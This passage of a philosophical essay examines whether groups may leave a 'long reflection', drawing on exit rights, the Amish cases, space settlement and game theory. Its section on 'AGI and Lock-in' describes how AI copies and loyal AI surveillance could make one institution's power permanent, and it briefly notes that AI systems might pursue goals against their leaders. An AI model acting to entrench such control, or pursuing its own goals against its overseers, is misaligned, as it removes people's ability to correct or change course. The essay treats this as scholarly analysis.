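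*Culture and Equality*, the book from which the essay comes, explains which losses those are. A believer whose church expels her loses its sacraments, which nobody else can provide. Her old friends may stop visiting, and the state cannot make them come. But if her employer sacks her for leaving the church, the loss of her job is gratuitous, and the state may forbid the sacking.

Barry compares modern defenders of group autonomy with the princes of the Holy Roman Empire. Under the 1555 Peace of Augsburg, a prince chose the religion of his territory, and subjects who disagreed had a right to emigrate, but only after paying off their debts to him, which could be impossible. Barry complains that today's defenders also praise the right to leave without insisting that people be able to use it.

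Gratuitous losses are harder to identify when a group owns everything in common. The Hutterites, Christians who live in farming colonies, share ownership as part of their faith. In *Hofer v. Hofer* (1970), members whom a colony had expelled sued for a share of its assets, and the Supreme Court of Canada ruled against them. The ruling respected the colony's religion, but someone who leaves with nothing after thirty years of work is little better off than the emigrants of 1555. If a group of leavers owned all its farms and vehicles in common, it could keep most of its members without using guards.

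### Kukathas's reply

Kukathas's archipelago of communities has no central power to reform them, and he accepts that some would mistreat their members. But an authority strong enough to correct every community could also oppress them all, and he would rather have many small tyrannies than one large one. Officials may also do great harm while believing they are helping. For much of the twentieth century, for example, Australian governments took Aboriginal children from their families, supposedly for the children's own good. Zucker is much more critical of such communities but also thinks that intervention rarely helps the women it is meant to protect.

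The argument is especially strong against an authority over all of humanity, because people could not flee it if it abused its powers, as they can flee an ordinary state. But the argument compares whole systems. A woman lives in only one community, and better ones elsewhere don't help her unless she can reach them. In *Exit, freedom and gender*, Kukathas (2013) himself treats the right to leave as dependent on the group a person is leaving, the society she would enter, and her role and status.

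An outside authority can do a lot to help her without governing the group. It could send a bus to the border every week and offer a flat and a year of language lessons to anyone who boards. That would give officials very little power over the people who stay.

### The Amish and the last two years of school

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972) concerned children whose parents had largely withdrawn from the society around them. Wisconsin required children to attend school until age 16. Three Amish fathers kept their children, who were 14 or 15, at home after the eighth grade, and a county court fined each father five dollars.

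The fathers wanted their children exempted from the last one or two years of required schooling. They did not object to elementary school, because Amish children need to read the Bible and deal with their neighbours. But they believed high school taught competition and worldly success, and took teenagers out of the community just when they should be learning to farm, keep house and take on the duties of the faith. Wisconsin's school superintendent had rejected a compromise their lawyer proposed, based on one in Pennsylvania, where Amish teenagers attended an Amish vocational school for three hours a week and did farm and household work the rest of the time.

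The Court ruled for the fathers. It accepted expert testimony that compulsory high school could destroy the Amish community, and it thought one or two more years of classes would do little for the children or the state. It also rejected the idea that the Amish could move somewhere more tolerant, since forced migration of religious minorities was one of the evils that led to the First Amendment. The ruling therefore let the Amish opt out without moving away.

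Wisconsin argued that some of the children would later leave the Amish and be unprepared for life outside. The Court called this highly speculative and said there was no specific evidence of members leaving, but two justices cited such evidence. Justice White, who voted with the majority but found the case close, noted that many young people left and that some might want to become nuclear physicists or ballet dancers. He would have seen the case very differently if the Amish had refused all schooling. Justice Douglas cited a defection rate of 30 per cent in one Pennsylvania church and reports of up to 50 per cent elsewhere.

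Douglas dissented in part because hardly anyone had asked the children what they wanted. He argued that exempting the parents imposed their religion on children who had rights of their own and were old enough to have opinions. Only Frieda Yoder had testified, and she said that her own beliefs kept her out of school, so Douglas agreed with the ruling in her father's case. He wanted new hearings for Barbara Miller and Vernon Yutzy. He thought it would be practical to ask every school-age Amish child in Wisconsin, since a 1968 survey had counted only 256. The majority replied that the state had prosecuted the parents, and that nobody claimed they were keeping their children out of school against the children's wishes. It left open what a court should do if a child did want to attend.

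Douglas was right that the children should have a say, but a hearing might not reveal much. A 14-year-old girl who contradicts her father in court still has to go home with him. Another may sincerely say that she wants no other life because she has never seen one.

The ruling would help some leavers much more than others. The Court relied heavily on three centuries of Amish history and said that few other groups could make such a case. It excluded groups that had just discovered a "progressive" way to raise children. An authority that followed the ruling would readily exempt an old religious community but demand much more evidence from a movement founded last year. This caution seems reasonable, since nobody knows how the new movement's children will turn out. The Court's preference for religion is harder to defend. It said that the Amish would have lost if they had rejected modern values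 on philosophical grounds, as Henry Thoreau did at Walden Pond. A reflection on what is valuable could hardly start by assuming that only religious reasons for leaving it count.

### What a person needs in order to leave

*Consenting Adults?* (Mazie 2005) describes *rumspringa*, a period when the Amish church releases teenagers from its rules. It begins at 16 and lasts a year or more. Teenagers can try cars, alcohol and rock music before they decide whether to join the church for good.

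*Rumspringa* comes before baptism, which matters because stricter Amish churches shun people who leave after being baptised but not those who never join. But it shows young people life outside better than it prepares them for it. Somebody who left school at 14 can find out what it is like to drive a car, but still lacks the schooling needed to become a nurse.

To leave, a person needs money, transport and somewhere that will take her in, as well as the information and skills that Baccarini and Perhat ask for. If any of these is missing, the others may be of little use. For example, a well-educated woman with savings still cannot leave if no country will give her a visa.

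A group might fear that preparing its children to leave would teach them to doubt everything. *The Right to Reasonable Exit and a Religious Education for Moderate Autonomy* proposes that schools should ensure pupils have a reasonable ability to leave if membership becomes too painful, but need not train them to choose all their beliefs rationally. A community that takes its beliefs from revelation could probably accept this aim more easily.

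Outsiders can meet some of these needs without entering the group, while others require power over what happens inside it.

| What a person needs | What outsiders can provide | What requires power inside the group |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of alternatives | Broadcasts, and letters from people who have left | Lessons on other ways of life |
| Education | Courses after arrival | A minimum of schooling for girls and boys |
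| Means | Transport and a grant | A share of common property and fair custody rules |
| Somewhere to go | Guaranteed admission and housing | Freedom to reach the border |

If a group left the reflection, its unhappy members would usually move to the society still taking part in it. That would work well if the authority running the reflection were decent and the group had left over a point of doctrine. If the group had left because the authority was cruel, its dissenters would have to choose between two bad governments.

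### Lock-in inside a group

Leaders might not need to stop people from leaving if they could keep them from wanting to. They could teach a single doctrine in every school and ban visitors and foreign news. Both methods take constant effort and often fail when outsiders live nearby, as the number of young people who leave the Amish suggests.

Technology might make the result permanent. A small settlement of believers could try the methods of MacAskill's hypothetical communist world government, such as cloning or artificial intelligence, and would meet less resistance. If parents could redesign their children's minds, they might also remove the ability to doubt. This would be lock-in even if it never affected anyone outside the settlement.

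Being unable to leave the group could affect a great many people over time. A settlement of 10,000 people who each live to 80 needs 125 births a year to keep its size. Over 10,000 years, that comes to 1.25 million people, none of whom chose to go. The founders would make up less than 1 per cent of everyone who ever lived there.

Letting unhappy members leave would not necessarily change the group's values. John Hostetler, an expert witness in the *Yoder* case, testified that the number of Old Order Amish had gradually risen over fifty years even though the church was losing members. A group that loses 30 per cent of each generation can keep its size if each couple raises about 2.9 children. Those who stay will mostly be people who are suited to the life, so the group may become more uniform with every generation. But that is much less worrying if anyone born there can still leave.

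People born in the settlement were never part of the reflection, so they cannot have left it as their ancestors did. Locke held that a father cannot consent for his son, so if the founders promised never to return, or gave up their share in the result, they could do so only for themselves. Their descendants would be more like the Sentinelese, who have neither joined nor refused. If some of them later asked to take part, the authority could not turn them away on the ground that their ancestors had chosen to leave 300 years earlier.

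Children born under the authority never chose the reflection either, and the authority's schools shape them too, as the group could point out. But the important question is how much of their upbringing children can undo as adults. A man who grew up Amish can study physics at 30, though he will find it hard, whereas someone whose parents had removed her ability to doubt could not begin to reconsider what they taught her.

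### When someone else controls the air

The astrobiologist Charles Cockell has spent years asking whether people could be free beyond the Earth. In the introduction to his book *Interplanetary Liberty*, Cockell (2022) points out that on the Moon or Mars somebody else may control even the oxygen people breathe. He thinks centralised power is inevitable there, because anarchy would soon be fatal in surroundings that kill instantly, and also beneficial, because good organisation keeps people alive.

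But the same organisation gives leaders power over everyone else. In *An essay on extraterrestrial liberty*, Cockell expects space settlements to need stricter safety rules than even polar bases. He also expects people there to depend on one another so much that leaders will have many ways to control them, while the usual obstacles to tyranny will be weak or missing. He fears that the laws needed to protect freedom would be so extensive that they would themselves become a kind of despotism.

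A settler on Mars who wants to leave her group needs a spacesuit to breathe outside and a ship to get away, and the people she wants to leave may control both. *Freedom Engineering* (Ground Based Space Matters, 2021), summarizing Cockell's ideas, notes that isolation from Earth could limit settlers' access to information and their economic opportunities. She may therefore know little about life elsewhere, and her training may be useful only in the settlement. *Essay on the Causes and Consequences of Extraterrestrial Tyranny* adds that vast distances encourage communities to keep to themselves and supply all their own needs, so there may be no neighbours to take her in. A settler whose group left Earth in the name of freedom might therefore have less freedom to leave than people who stayed under the reflection, who could at least move to another country.

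Cockell's remedy is partly engineering. *Liberty and the Limits to the Extraterrestrial State* calls for institutions that encourage competition and break up monopolies, and treats oxygen production as the clearest case. In *Freedom Engineering in Space*, an interview with Space Settlement Progress, he suggests producing as much oxygen and as many spacesuits as possible. He admits that liberty is never cheap, but thinks these measures might add little cost because a safe settlement needs spare equipment anyway.

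Spare equipment makes people safer, but it makes them freer only if different people control it. Suppose 100 settlers have two oxygen plants, each able to supply everybody. If one plant breaks down, everyone can still breathe, but a manager who runs both can still threaten to cut off anyone's oxygen. If each plant has an independent operator, a settler who quarrels with one can get oxygen from the other, unless both operators agree to refuse her.

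Even then, she can change her supplier but not leave the settlement. People on an interstellar worldship, which Cockell's collection *The Institutions of Extraterrestrial Liberty* (2022) also considers, would be even worse off. If the voyage took centuries, most passengers would be born and die on board. They would be in the position of Hume's sleeping passenger, except that they would never have lived on land.

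### A group may go if its members may go

One possible rule would let a group leave the reflection only if its own members may leave the group. Beran sets a similar condition for regions that want to secede, which must let their own districts secede. The rule is appealing because a group that claims the freedom to leave can hardly object to granting it to its members.

The country of five million could probably meet this condition. It would have to let the people who voted against leaving move away with their property, and teach its children enough to follow them later. A worldship could not meet it, so the rule would forbid one even if everybody aboard at launch was an adult volunteer. That seems right if the passengers mean to have children. However, an authority that let no group leave the Earth would be in a poor position to insist on the rule, since it would be preventing everybody's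 children from leaving too.

The main objection is that inspectors would have to check, which means talking to women and teenagers in private, reading the schoolbooks and finding out who owns the land. A group that must admit inspectors is still subject to enforcement, and it may have left to get away from such people. An authority that wanted to keep a group in could also withhold permission indefinitely by finding some fault with its divorce law every year. Checking only once, before the group leaves, would avoid much of this interference, but it would protect only the people alive at the time.

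The best compromise is to rely mainly on help from outside. Any member could ask to speak alone with a visitor from a body other than the authority, and could leave with that visitor. The visitors would have no say in how the group worshipped, farmed or chose its leaders. The group could fairly complain that this is still outside control, but it would be much less control than Kukathas fears. The group would also have to provide some basic schooling (the Amish parents in Wisconsin accepted eight years), because a girl who cannot read and has never heard of the visitors is unlikely to ask for one.

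No visitors could reach a group that had travelled far enough into space. For its members to be able to leave, the group would have to carry return ships, separately controlled oxygen plants and a radio that the leaders could not switch off. Inspectors could check these before launch. Afterwards, nobody could stop the leaders from seizing the oxygen plants or dismantling the ships for parts, and a child born on board might never learn that it had once been possible to return.

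## Whether leaving brings back the danger of lock-in

A group that travels beyond everyone's reach may trap its own children. It might also decide the future of the people it left behind, who could start to fear this long before anyone departed. Stocker argues in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection* that breaking the reflection would be rational, though selfish, for a group that believes it would gain more by being the first to explore the galaxy than by waiting for the reflection to finish. He compares such a group to the Allies, who may have had good reason to build nuclear weapons before the Axis powers could, despite the risk to humanity.

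The more people expect someone to break the reflection, the more attractive breaking it also becomes, because waiting for its result is worth less. More groups then break it themselves, which makes an early end even more likely. Stocker concludes that once people knew this, they would put the chance of completing the reflection at zero.

A full case against exit must show that some group would have a motive and would take decisive action or outgrow everyone else, that the rest could not stop it, and that the power it gained would last. Many departures would not meet all of these conditions.

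### The reward for going first

A game between two groups helps test Stocker's argument. Each group decides whether to stay in the reflection or leave to claim distant resources, without knowing what the other will do. The numbers below are invented and show what each outcome is worth to the group choosing.

| Choice | If the other group stays | If the other group leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Stay | 4 | 0 |
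| Leave | 3 or 5 | 1 |

Suppose first that leaving alone pays 3. If the other group will stay with probability p, staying is worth 4p on average and leaving is worth 3p + (1 − p), or 2p + 1. Staying is therefore better whenever p is more than one half. Two groups that trust each other will both stay, and neither could do better by leaving, but if they distrust each other, both will leave and get 1 each instead of the 4 they would have got if both had stayed.

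The spiral that Stocker describes can happen in this game, but so can the reverse, because each sign that one group intends to stay makes staying more attractive to the other. The chance of completing the reflection is therefore not zero, and it depends on what the groups expect of each other.

If a group gets 5 by leaving alone, and p is the probability that the other group stays, then leaving is worth 5p + (1 − p), or 4p + 1. That is always 1 more than the 4p it gets by staying. Each group does better by leaving even if it is certain the other will stay, so both leave and get 1. In this case Stocker is right, and trust alone cannot keep the reflection going.

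Trust is also harder to sustain among many groups. Suppose there are 100 groups, a group that leaves on its own gets 3, and those that stay get nothing if any group leaves. If each group is 99 per cent likely to stay, independently of the others, the chance that all 99 others stay is only 37 per cent, so a group should leave. Staying becomes the better choice only when each group is about 99.3 per cent likely to stay.

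So it matters whether the reward for setting out alone is that large. The selfish explorer in Stocker's example is slightly puzzling, because settling a galaxy takes far longer than a lifetime. People who don't care about the distant future have little use for a galaxy, and people who want one for their remote descendants should also want those descendants to live well, which the reflection would investigate how to do. The groups most likely to be tempted care a great deal about the distant future and believe they have nothing left to learn about it, so they would expect to lose something by waiting and gain nothing.

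Sharing also looks better to people who would already have plenty. In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), MacAskill points out that, for countries racing to develop advanced AI, a sure 80 per cent of a very large pie is much better than an 80 per cent chance of the whole pie. This is true for anyone who would value their thousandth galaxy less than their first. Someone who valued every galaxy equally would be indifferent between the two options, and would gain the most from leaving on their own.

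In the same essay, MacAskill notes that countries able to watch each other face such choices repeatedly, which makes cooperation easier. Suppose the game with a reward of 5 is played every year, and a group that leaves can expect the other to leave the next year and stay away. The group that leaves gets 5 in the first year and 1 in each later year, whereas it would get 4 every year if both stayed. Leaving is better for the group only if it values each year less than a quarter as much as the year before.

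But a decisive act ends the game, since nobody can retaliate against a group that has already won. Repetition helps only if such an act requires long, visible preparations that others can respond to. A launch site that takes ten years to build gives them time, but a small probe assembled in a warehouse might not.

Stocker thinks that only authoritarian institutions could stop groups from pursuing their own interests. In the game, however, leaving doesn't have to be made impossible. A penalty of 2 for leaving alone would reduce the reward from 5 to 3, and two groups that trusted each other would then stay. Somebody would still have to be strong enough to impose the penalty on a well-armed group, which is easier than controlling everybody but not trivial.

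He also considers a much shorter reflection. If powerful computers could finish the work in a few days, people would have little time to race each other. But they could still make irreversible mistakes while building the computers.

### Leaving for everyone's good

Concern for humanity might also lead a group to break the reflection. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes several agents who can each take an action that would affect everyone. All want what is best for everyone, but they disagree about whether the action would help. Each estimates its value, with a random error that is as likely to make the estimate too high as too low, and acts if the estimate is positive.

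If several agents averaged their estimates of an action's benefits, most of the errors would cancel out. But if any of them can act alone, the most optimistic one decides for all, and that agent has probably overestimated the benefits. If each of N agents has a probability p of wrongly judging a harmful action to be good, the chance that at least one acts is 1 − (1 − p)^N.

In one of their cases, the true value of the action is −1 and the errors in agents' estimates have a standard deviation of 1. A single agent would wrongly go ahead about 16 per cent of the time. The chance that at least one agent does so is about 50 per cent with four agents and 97 per cent with twenty, even though no individual agent is more reckless.

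Bostrom and colleagues give the example of rabbits in Australia. Many people could have introduced wild rabbits there, but it took only one who thought it was a good idea. Thomas Austin, a landowner, imported a few in 1859, expecting them to do little harm, and their descendants ruined large areas of farmland.

Suppose that during a long reflection, twenty countries could launch self-copying probes to build what they considered the best possible civilisation, and nineteen of them thought it was too soon. The twentieth might be as kind and careful as the others but mistaken about the value of waiting. A right to leave that covered such launches would let the country most confident about launching decide for all twenty.

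The paper recommends a "principle of conformity", under which agents in this position become less willing to act alone. They could share their evidence. They could also allow for their own estimate probably being too high if everyone else has decided against the action. In one version of the model, an agent who is one of two should act only if it estimates the action's value to be at least 0.54, and with four agents the threshold rises to 1. Or the agents could vote and respect the outcome, which Bostrom and colleagues sum up as "comply in action, defy in thought". This is close to the thin version of the reflection, where a people may believe whatever it likes as long as it keeps to the restraint.

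Agents who adjust their decisions like this largely avoid the problem, so *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, an online reply, criticises the habit of treating the curse as affecting all agents, however they reason. But a group that believes God has revealed the truth to it probably won't become less confident just because nineteen other countries disagree.

History provides a stronger objection. Bostrom and colleagues accept that much of what people now see as progress began with dissidents whose contemporaries disapproved of them. They mention Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War, although most of the officials with access to them presumably thought nobody should leak them. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, another online reply, emphasizes this concession. Bostrom and colleagues' own answer to the objection is that successes may be easier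 to remember than failures.

The record of past dissidents is a good reason to let groups publish, preach and live differently. It is much weaker evidence about acts that would settle the long-term future. When those dissidents were wrong, others could usually argue with them and repair some of the damage. There can be no historical example of somebody acting alone and ending humanity's ability to choose, because humanity still has that ability.

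The curse can also affect the people who stay. If every group had to agree before the reflection could end, the most pessimistic group would decide when it ended, just as one permanent member of the UN Security Council can block a resolution that all the others support. The reflection would tend to last too long even if everybody voted in good faith, which is another way to get the endless delay that Hanson feared.

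### Small risks over a long time

Even a group that is very unlikely to carry out a decisive act adds to the danger if the reflection lasts for thousands of years. Suppose that 1,000 groups are capable of such an act, and that each has a 0.01 per cent chance of carrying it out in any given century. Over 10,000 years, there would be 100,000 separate opportunities for it to happen. The probability that no group does it in that time is 0.9999 to the power of 100,000, or about 0.005 per cent.

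The next table gives the chance that the period of reflection ends without a decisive act, for different numbers of capable groups and lengths of the period. Each group's risk per century stays the same.

| Capable groups | 100 years | 1,000 years | 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |
| 100 | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 1,000 | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |

These figures apply if the groups decide independently. If all 1,000 always made the same decision, they would be no more dangerous than a single group, and the chance of getting through 10,000 years would be 99 per cent. The risk from real groups would be in between, because they would share evidence and some mistakes.

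The calculation is alarming, but it holds even if none of the 1,000 groups has left the reflection. A state that takes part in the debate while keeping self-copying probes ready for launch counts as one of them, while a monastery that has withdrawn and has no such capability does not. Banning exit would lower the risk only if it reduced the number of capable groups or made them less likely to act.

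Leaving does matter if it frees a dangerous group from controls that were working. Suppose that inspections reduce each group's risk to one in ten million per century, and that ten of the 1,000 groups then leave and their risk returns to 0.01 per cent per century. The chance of getting through 10,000 years without lock-in falls from 99 per cent to about 90 per cent, and the ten leavers together pose roughly ten times as much risk as the other 990 combined. If the ten had no means of taking a decisive act, as with fishing villages, their departure would not change the risk.

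### Outgrowing everyone else

A leaver might come to dominate the world through ordinary economic growth. Suppose a country with 1 per cent of the world economy leaves a reflection whose members have agreed not to grow their economies. If its economy grows by 3 per cent a year, it will equal the rest of the world combined after about 155 years, and will be 99 times as large as the rest after another 155. If the other countries grow by 2 per cent a year, it will catch up with them in about 470 years, which is still early in a reflection of 10,000 years.

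The country would never have done anything that restraint forbids. It would have built factories and trained engineers as countries do now, and each year would have looked much like the one before. If the others waited for an irreversible act before responding, they might respond too late to make any difference.

The other countries would probably notice well before then. If they also began to grow by 3 per cent a year after 100 years, the leaver would have about 16 per cent of the world economy and would keep that share. The others would have protected themselves, but one small country would have ended the standstill for everybody. A reflection that required a static economy therefore could not survive many departures, while one that let its members grow would be much less vulnerable.

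A country can have the largest economy without controlling other countries. The United States left the British Empire in the eighteenth century and had a larger economy than Britain by the end of the nineteenth, but Britain still governed itself. Overtaking the rest is dangerous only if the leader can use its wealth to stop other countries from making their own decisions.

Growth on Earth must also slow eventually. An economy that grew by 3 per cent a year for 10,000 years would multiply by a number with 129 digits, which no country could manage with the land and energy inside its borders. To keep pulling ahead, a leaver would need resources from elsewhere.

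The solar system has plenty of unclaimed resources. The Sun produces about a billion times as much energy as reaches the Earth, enough for about 700 years of growth at 3 per cent if an economy could grow in proportion to its energy supply. In the Forethought essay, MacAskill warns that a country or company could seize unclaimed resources in the solar system and turn a temporary technological lead into permanent material superiority without attacking anyone. Almost all the resources that anyone could ever use lie outside the solar system. He thinks it reasonably likely that whoever takes them first will keep them, a rule he calls "seizers keepers", and fears that this could squander almost all of the future's potential value.

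The faster economies can grow, the more dangerous a first move is. MacAskill worries that advanced AI could make an economy double every six months. A country that began with 1 per cent of the world economy and grew at that rate would match the rest of the world in a little over three years if the rest did not grow. Even if all countries could grow equally fast, one with a year's head start would be four times as large as a rival that had begun at the same size. At 3 per cent annual growth, it would be only 3 per cent larger. So the case against exit is much stronger in a world where automated industry can expand into space than in one that resembles the present, where other countries would have decades to respond.

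### Making power last

Power has always changed hands eventually, so even a leaver that dominated everyone else might not do so for long. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) ask whether advanced AI could change this. They assume artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a person.

They first consider why governments have not lasted. Some lost wars, as Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" did after 12 years. Leaders grew old and died, and their successors had different ideas. New technologies changed what people valued, and soldiers or officials sometimes joined a revolt or let one succeed. An institution that relied on AI might avoid all of these problems if it had no rivals.

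An institution's founders could first preserve their values in more detail than any written constitution allows by training an artificial mind to understand them. Unlike a text, that mind could explain what they would have thought about a situation they never imagined. To prevent accidents or slow decay from altering it, the institution could keep copies in many places and use error-correcting codes, which detect and repair damaged data.

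AI systems would then do the work of soldiers, officials and engineers, so the institution would not depend on people who might change their minds. The AI systems might also change as they learned. To guard against this, the institution could start a fresh copy of the original mind for every important decision, or consult many copies with slightly different experiences and follow the majority. It could also run far more loyal AI systems than there were people, and use them to watch anyone who might be a threat.

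Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman conclude that an institution with uncontested military and economic dominance could pursue almost any set of values for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions. The main exception would be if it met a powerful alien civilisation. They are less confident that the institution could keep its AI systems loyal than that it could store information. They are assessing what would be feasible, not what is likely to happen.

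The paper's argument supplies the last step in the case against exit, but it does not apply only to those who leave. A country with 1 per cent of the world economy is far from uncontested dominance on the day it leaves. The paper's central example is an institution that a large majority of the world's economic and military powers create and give the means to defend itself. An authority over the reflection would fit that description far better than any group that had left.

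Such an institution would also have to stop people from leaving. The paper lists rivals who settle uninhabited parts of space among the threats the institution must prevent, since they could build a civilisation strong enough to challenge it. If an authority over the reflection became such an institution, a successful departure might be the only thing that kept its values from lasting forever.

Too many departures could have a different permanent effect. One example of lock-in in *AGI and Lock-in* is a future in which independent groups spread through space in different directions until they can never coordinate again. No single set of values would prevail, and each group might be free to change its own. But humanity could no longer make any decision together, including whether to stop one group from creating vast numbers of suffering beings.

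### The reply from markets and democracy

In *Liberalism Forever* (2026), the philosopher Goldstein and the legal scholar Salib doubt that anyone would gain such dominance. They argue that markets and democratic government are the best way to manage even a future with advanced AI and settlements across space. They point out that no institution in history has been dominant in the sense that Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman require, and they call it a strong assumption that one would be. In their view, lock-in depends mainly on how institutions work rather than on what technology makes possible.

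Elections, separate branches of government and individual rights exist partly to stop one body from gaining permanent control. Goldstein and Salib don't see why the many different groups in a liberal society would agree to give up these protections. They also suggest that AI systems might have their own goals and come into conflict with the leaders who relied on them, as human supporters do.

The lack of a precedent is good evidence about the present but weaker evidence about the future. Past rulers depended on people who could grow old, disobey or change sides, and *AGI and Lock-in* argues that future rulers might not. It also notes that a world government has been technically feasible only for a short time, so we can infer little from its absence so far. The reply about elections and rights works best for groups that remain inside a liberal order. Those who leave may do so to escape such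 rules, and a small dictatorship that outgrew the other groups would not need their agreement.

*Liberalism Forever* also answers the fear of "seizers keepers" with an economic argument. John D. Rockefeller and Andrew Carnegie gained enormous early advantages in oil and steel, but neither Standard Oil nor U.S. Steel dominates its world market today. Through trade, resources tend to reach the people who can make the best use of them, whoever owned them first. An owner who refuses to sell encourages others to invent substitutes. If a company still becomes too powerful, a democratic government can break it up, as the United States did with Standard Oil.

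However, antitrust law is poorly suited to dealing with groups that leave. The American government could break up Standard Oil because the company was subject to American law, but a group that has seceded or left the Earth may not be subject to any government's law. The example supports keeping large owners under a common authority. That would be a reason to let groups opt out of the debate rather than withdraw from all common rules.

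Trade could restrain leavers even without a common law. MacAskill worries that two groups might have nothing to exchange if each wanted as much of the universe as possible, valued every part of it equally and didn't mind when it got it. Goldstein and Salib reply that the groups could still specialise. One might study propulsion while the other learned to turn matter into better computers, and both would then get more from whatever they owned. Even a much less advanced group can have something to sell, as a surgeon who types faster than her secretary still gains by leaving the typing to him.

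This is a good reason to expect some trade between leavers and the people who stayed, and trade gives each side a reason not to destroy the other. But trade would not necessarily make them equal. If one group owns almost all the Sun's energy, it can sell a little of it on excellent terms and remain far richer. The rest of humanity can replace oil with other fuels, but energy and matter in general have no obvious substitute. Goldstein and Salib think that property rights work best when they divide resources into medium-sized shares, which can include shares that people acquired by getting there first. A single group that claimed most of the solar system would not leave medium-sized shares for others.

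They also worry less about lock-in itself. Markets can serve people's preferences even when those people are selfish and never improve morally, so a world with fixed values might still have high welfare. They acknowledge that this is less reassuring if welfare consists of something other than getting what one prefers, such as pleasure, friendship or art. A defender of the reflection would reply that the reflection should study this question, and that humanity should not let a group fix its values before the question is answered.

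Goldstein and Salib's criticism of the reflection itself is more damaging. If the world economy grows by even 3 per cent a year, in 200 years it will be more than 360 times as large and society will have changed radically. They argue that a 200-year reflection would have to prevent this change in order to prepare for it. Blocking ordinary growth would mean stopping people from starting businesses, inventing things and trading freely, which Goldstein and Salib consider illiberal.

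This is a strong objection to a static world, and it also undermines part of the case against exit. If the only way to prevent a leaver from outgrowing the others is to forbid everyone to grow, people have a good reason to leave. Ord's thin version of the reflection avoids this problem because it lets people get on with their lives. Everyone could grow at 3 per cent, and a country that left would gain on the rest only if it grew faster.

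A conflict with growth remains, but it takes longer to appear. For a few decades, people could probably get richer without using the resources of other planets. Over thousands of years, a rule against taking those resources would limit how rich people could become. The longer the reflection lasts, the more its restraint would resemble the limits on growth that Goldstein and Salib reject, and the more groups would want to escape it.

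### Whose future changes

If these objections are right, the danger depends more on what a group can do to outsiders after it leaves than on whether it leaves.

A monastery that ignores the debate affects only its own members. The same could be true of the country of five million, as long as it keeps its laboratories safe and claims nothing beyond its borders. Even if it locked in its doctrine at home, outsiders would be free to choose their own future.

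A state that launches self-copying probes or takes most of the Sun's energy changes what everyone else can do, even if it never threatens them. A state that left only to avoid the debate can have the same effect if an engineered plague escapes from its laboratory.

Some departures can become dangerous to outsiders over time. A country with 1 per cent of the world economy affects few outsiders in the year it leaves. If it grows faster than the rest for a century, it may gain the means to control them, even if its founders never wanted that. The people who let it go would have been right on the evidence they had, but their great-grandchildren might still have to reconsider the decision while the country was small enough to bargain with.

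Even a harmless departure can start a race if outsiders cannot check what the leavers are building. In the two-group game, a group leaves when it thinks the other is likely to leave. A rich state that expelled all foreigners and built a large launch site might therefore cause others to launch first, even if it only wanted to study the stars.

The size of a claim also matters. A thousand settlers living on a single asteroid take almost nothing from the people on Earth, who have millions of others to use. But if the settlers own their asteroid simply because they reached it first, a group with enough self-copying machines could claim all the others by the same rule.

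## Space settlement as a way out

Going into space looks like the most complete way to leave the reflection, because it takes a group away from everybody else's laws, neighbours and police, though a ship could still reach settlers on an asteroid within a few years. But MacAskill wanted humanity to postpone settling other star systems, so a right to leave that covered every kind of settlement would defeat the purpose of the reflection.

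How serious this conflict is depends on how far the group goes. People on Earth can talk to a habitat in orbit, supply it and bring its crew home, but they could do none of this for a ship near another star.

| | Habitat near Earth | Settlement on Mars | Mission to the nearest star |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel time | Hours to orbit, about three days to the Moon | Six to nine months, with a good launch date every 26 months | Over 42 years at a tenth of light speed |
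| Signal delay, one way | Up to 1.3 seconds | 3 to 22 minutes | Over 4 years on arrival |
| Dependence on Earth | Regular supplies | Heavy at first, perhaps none later | None after launch |
| Recall | Within days | Two or three years at first, perhaps impossible later | Only if the travellers cooperate |

### Near Earth

In May 1991 the cosmonaut Sergei Krikalev flew to the space station Mir as a citizen of the Soviet Union. The Soviet Union dissolved while he was in orbit, and he landed the following March in newly independent Kazakhstan. Losing his state did not make Krikalev independent, since he still needed people on the ground to send supplies and bring him home.

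A group living in orbit or on the Moon would be in much the same position. Even if it grew its own food, inspectors or missiles could reach it within days. Leaving would be closer to opting out than to seceding, and it would breach no restraint, because the group could return and others could dismantle what it had built. A religious community could gain some distance from its neighbours this way, but little protection from a hostile world government.

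### Mars

Some people have a financial reason to settle Mars without waiting for humanity to reflect first. Fortune (2026) reports that SpaceX has granted its chief executive, Elon Musk, a billion shares that he receives only if the company is worth $7.5 trillion and a permanent colony on Mars has at least a million inhabitants. But SpaceX has warned investors that its plans for the Moon and Mars rely on unproven technologies and may never become commercially viable, according to Reuters' *SpaceX says unproven AI space data centers may not be commercially viable* (2026).

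A small outpost on Mars would be reversible. A dozen people could come home within two or three years, most of it spent waiting for the planets to line up. Evacuating a city of a million would take ten launch opportunities, spread over about 20 years, if 1,000 ships left at each one with 100 people aboard. Gravity on Mars is also only 38 per cent of Earth's, and nobody knows whether someone who grew up there could live on Earth.

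While the city depended on Earth for medicines and machine parts, the authority could threaten to stop sending them. Carrying out the threat would kill people, including children who had never chosen to live there, so a decent authority would hesitate to make it. Once the city could make everything it needed, the threat would be useless. A settlement on Mars would therefore start out reversible and gradually become irreversible, perhaps with no clear moment when it changed.

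### Another star

Proxima Centauri, the nearest star after the Sun, is about 4.2 light years away. A ship travelling at a tenth of the speed of light, far faster than any that people have built, would take over 42 years to get there.

An order to stop would travel at the speed of light, but the ship would keep moving away from it. If the ship travelled at a tenth of the speed of light, an order sent *t* years after launch would arrive *t*/0.9 years after launch. An order sent after 20 years would therefore arrive after about 22 years, when the ship was 2.2 light years from Earth. If the crew turned round at once and came back at the same speed, they would be home about 44 years after launch.

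An order would have to leave Earth within about 38 years of launch to reach the ship before it arrived. If the reflection lasted 10,000 years, people would have less than 0.5% of that time to change their minds about the mission. Later orders would take over four years to reach the settlers, and the reply would take just as long. Any self-copying machines the settlers had brought might leave for other stars in the meantime.

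### Why a settler does not legally leave

The main law on space settlement is the Outer Space Treaty of 1967. Every country that has launched people into orbit belongs to it. Its drafters were thinking of astronauts, not groups escaping a world authority, but it already determines much of a settler's legal position.

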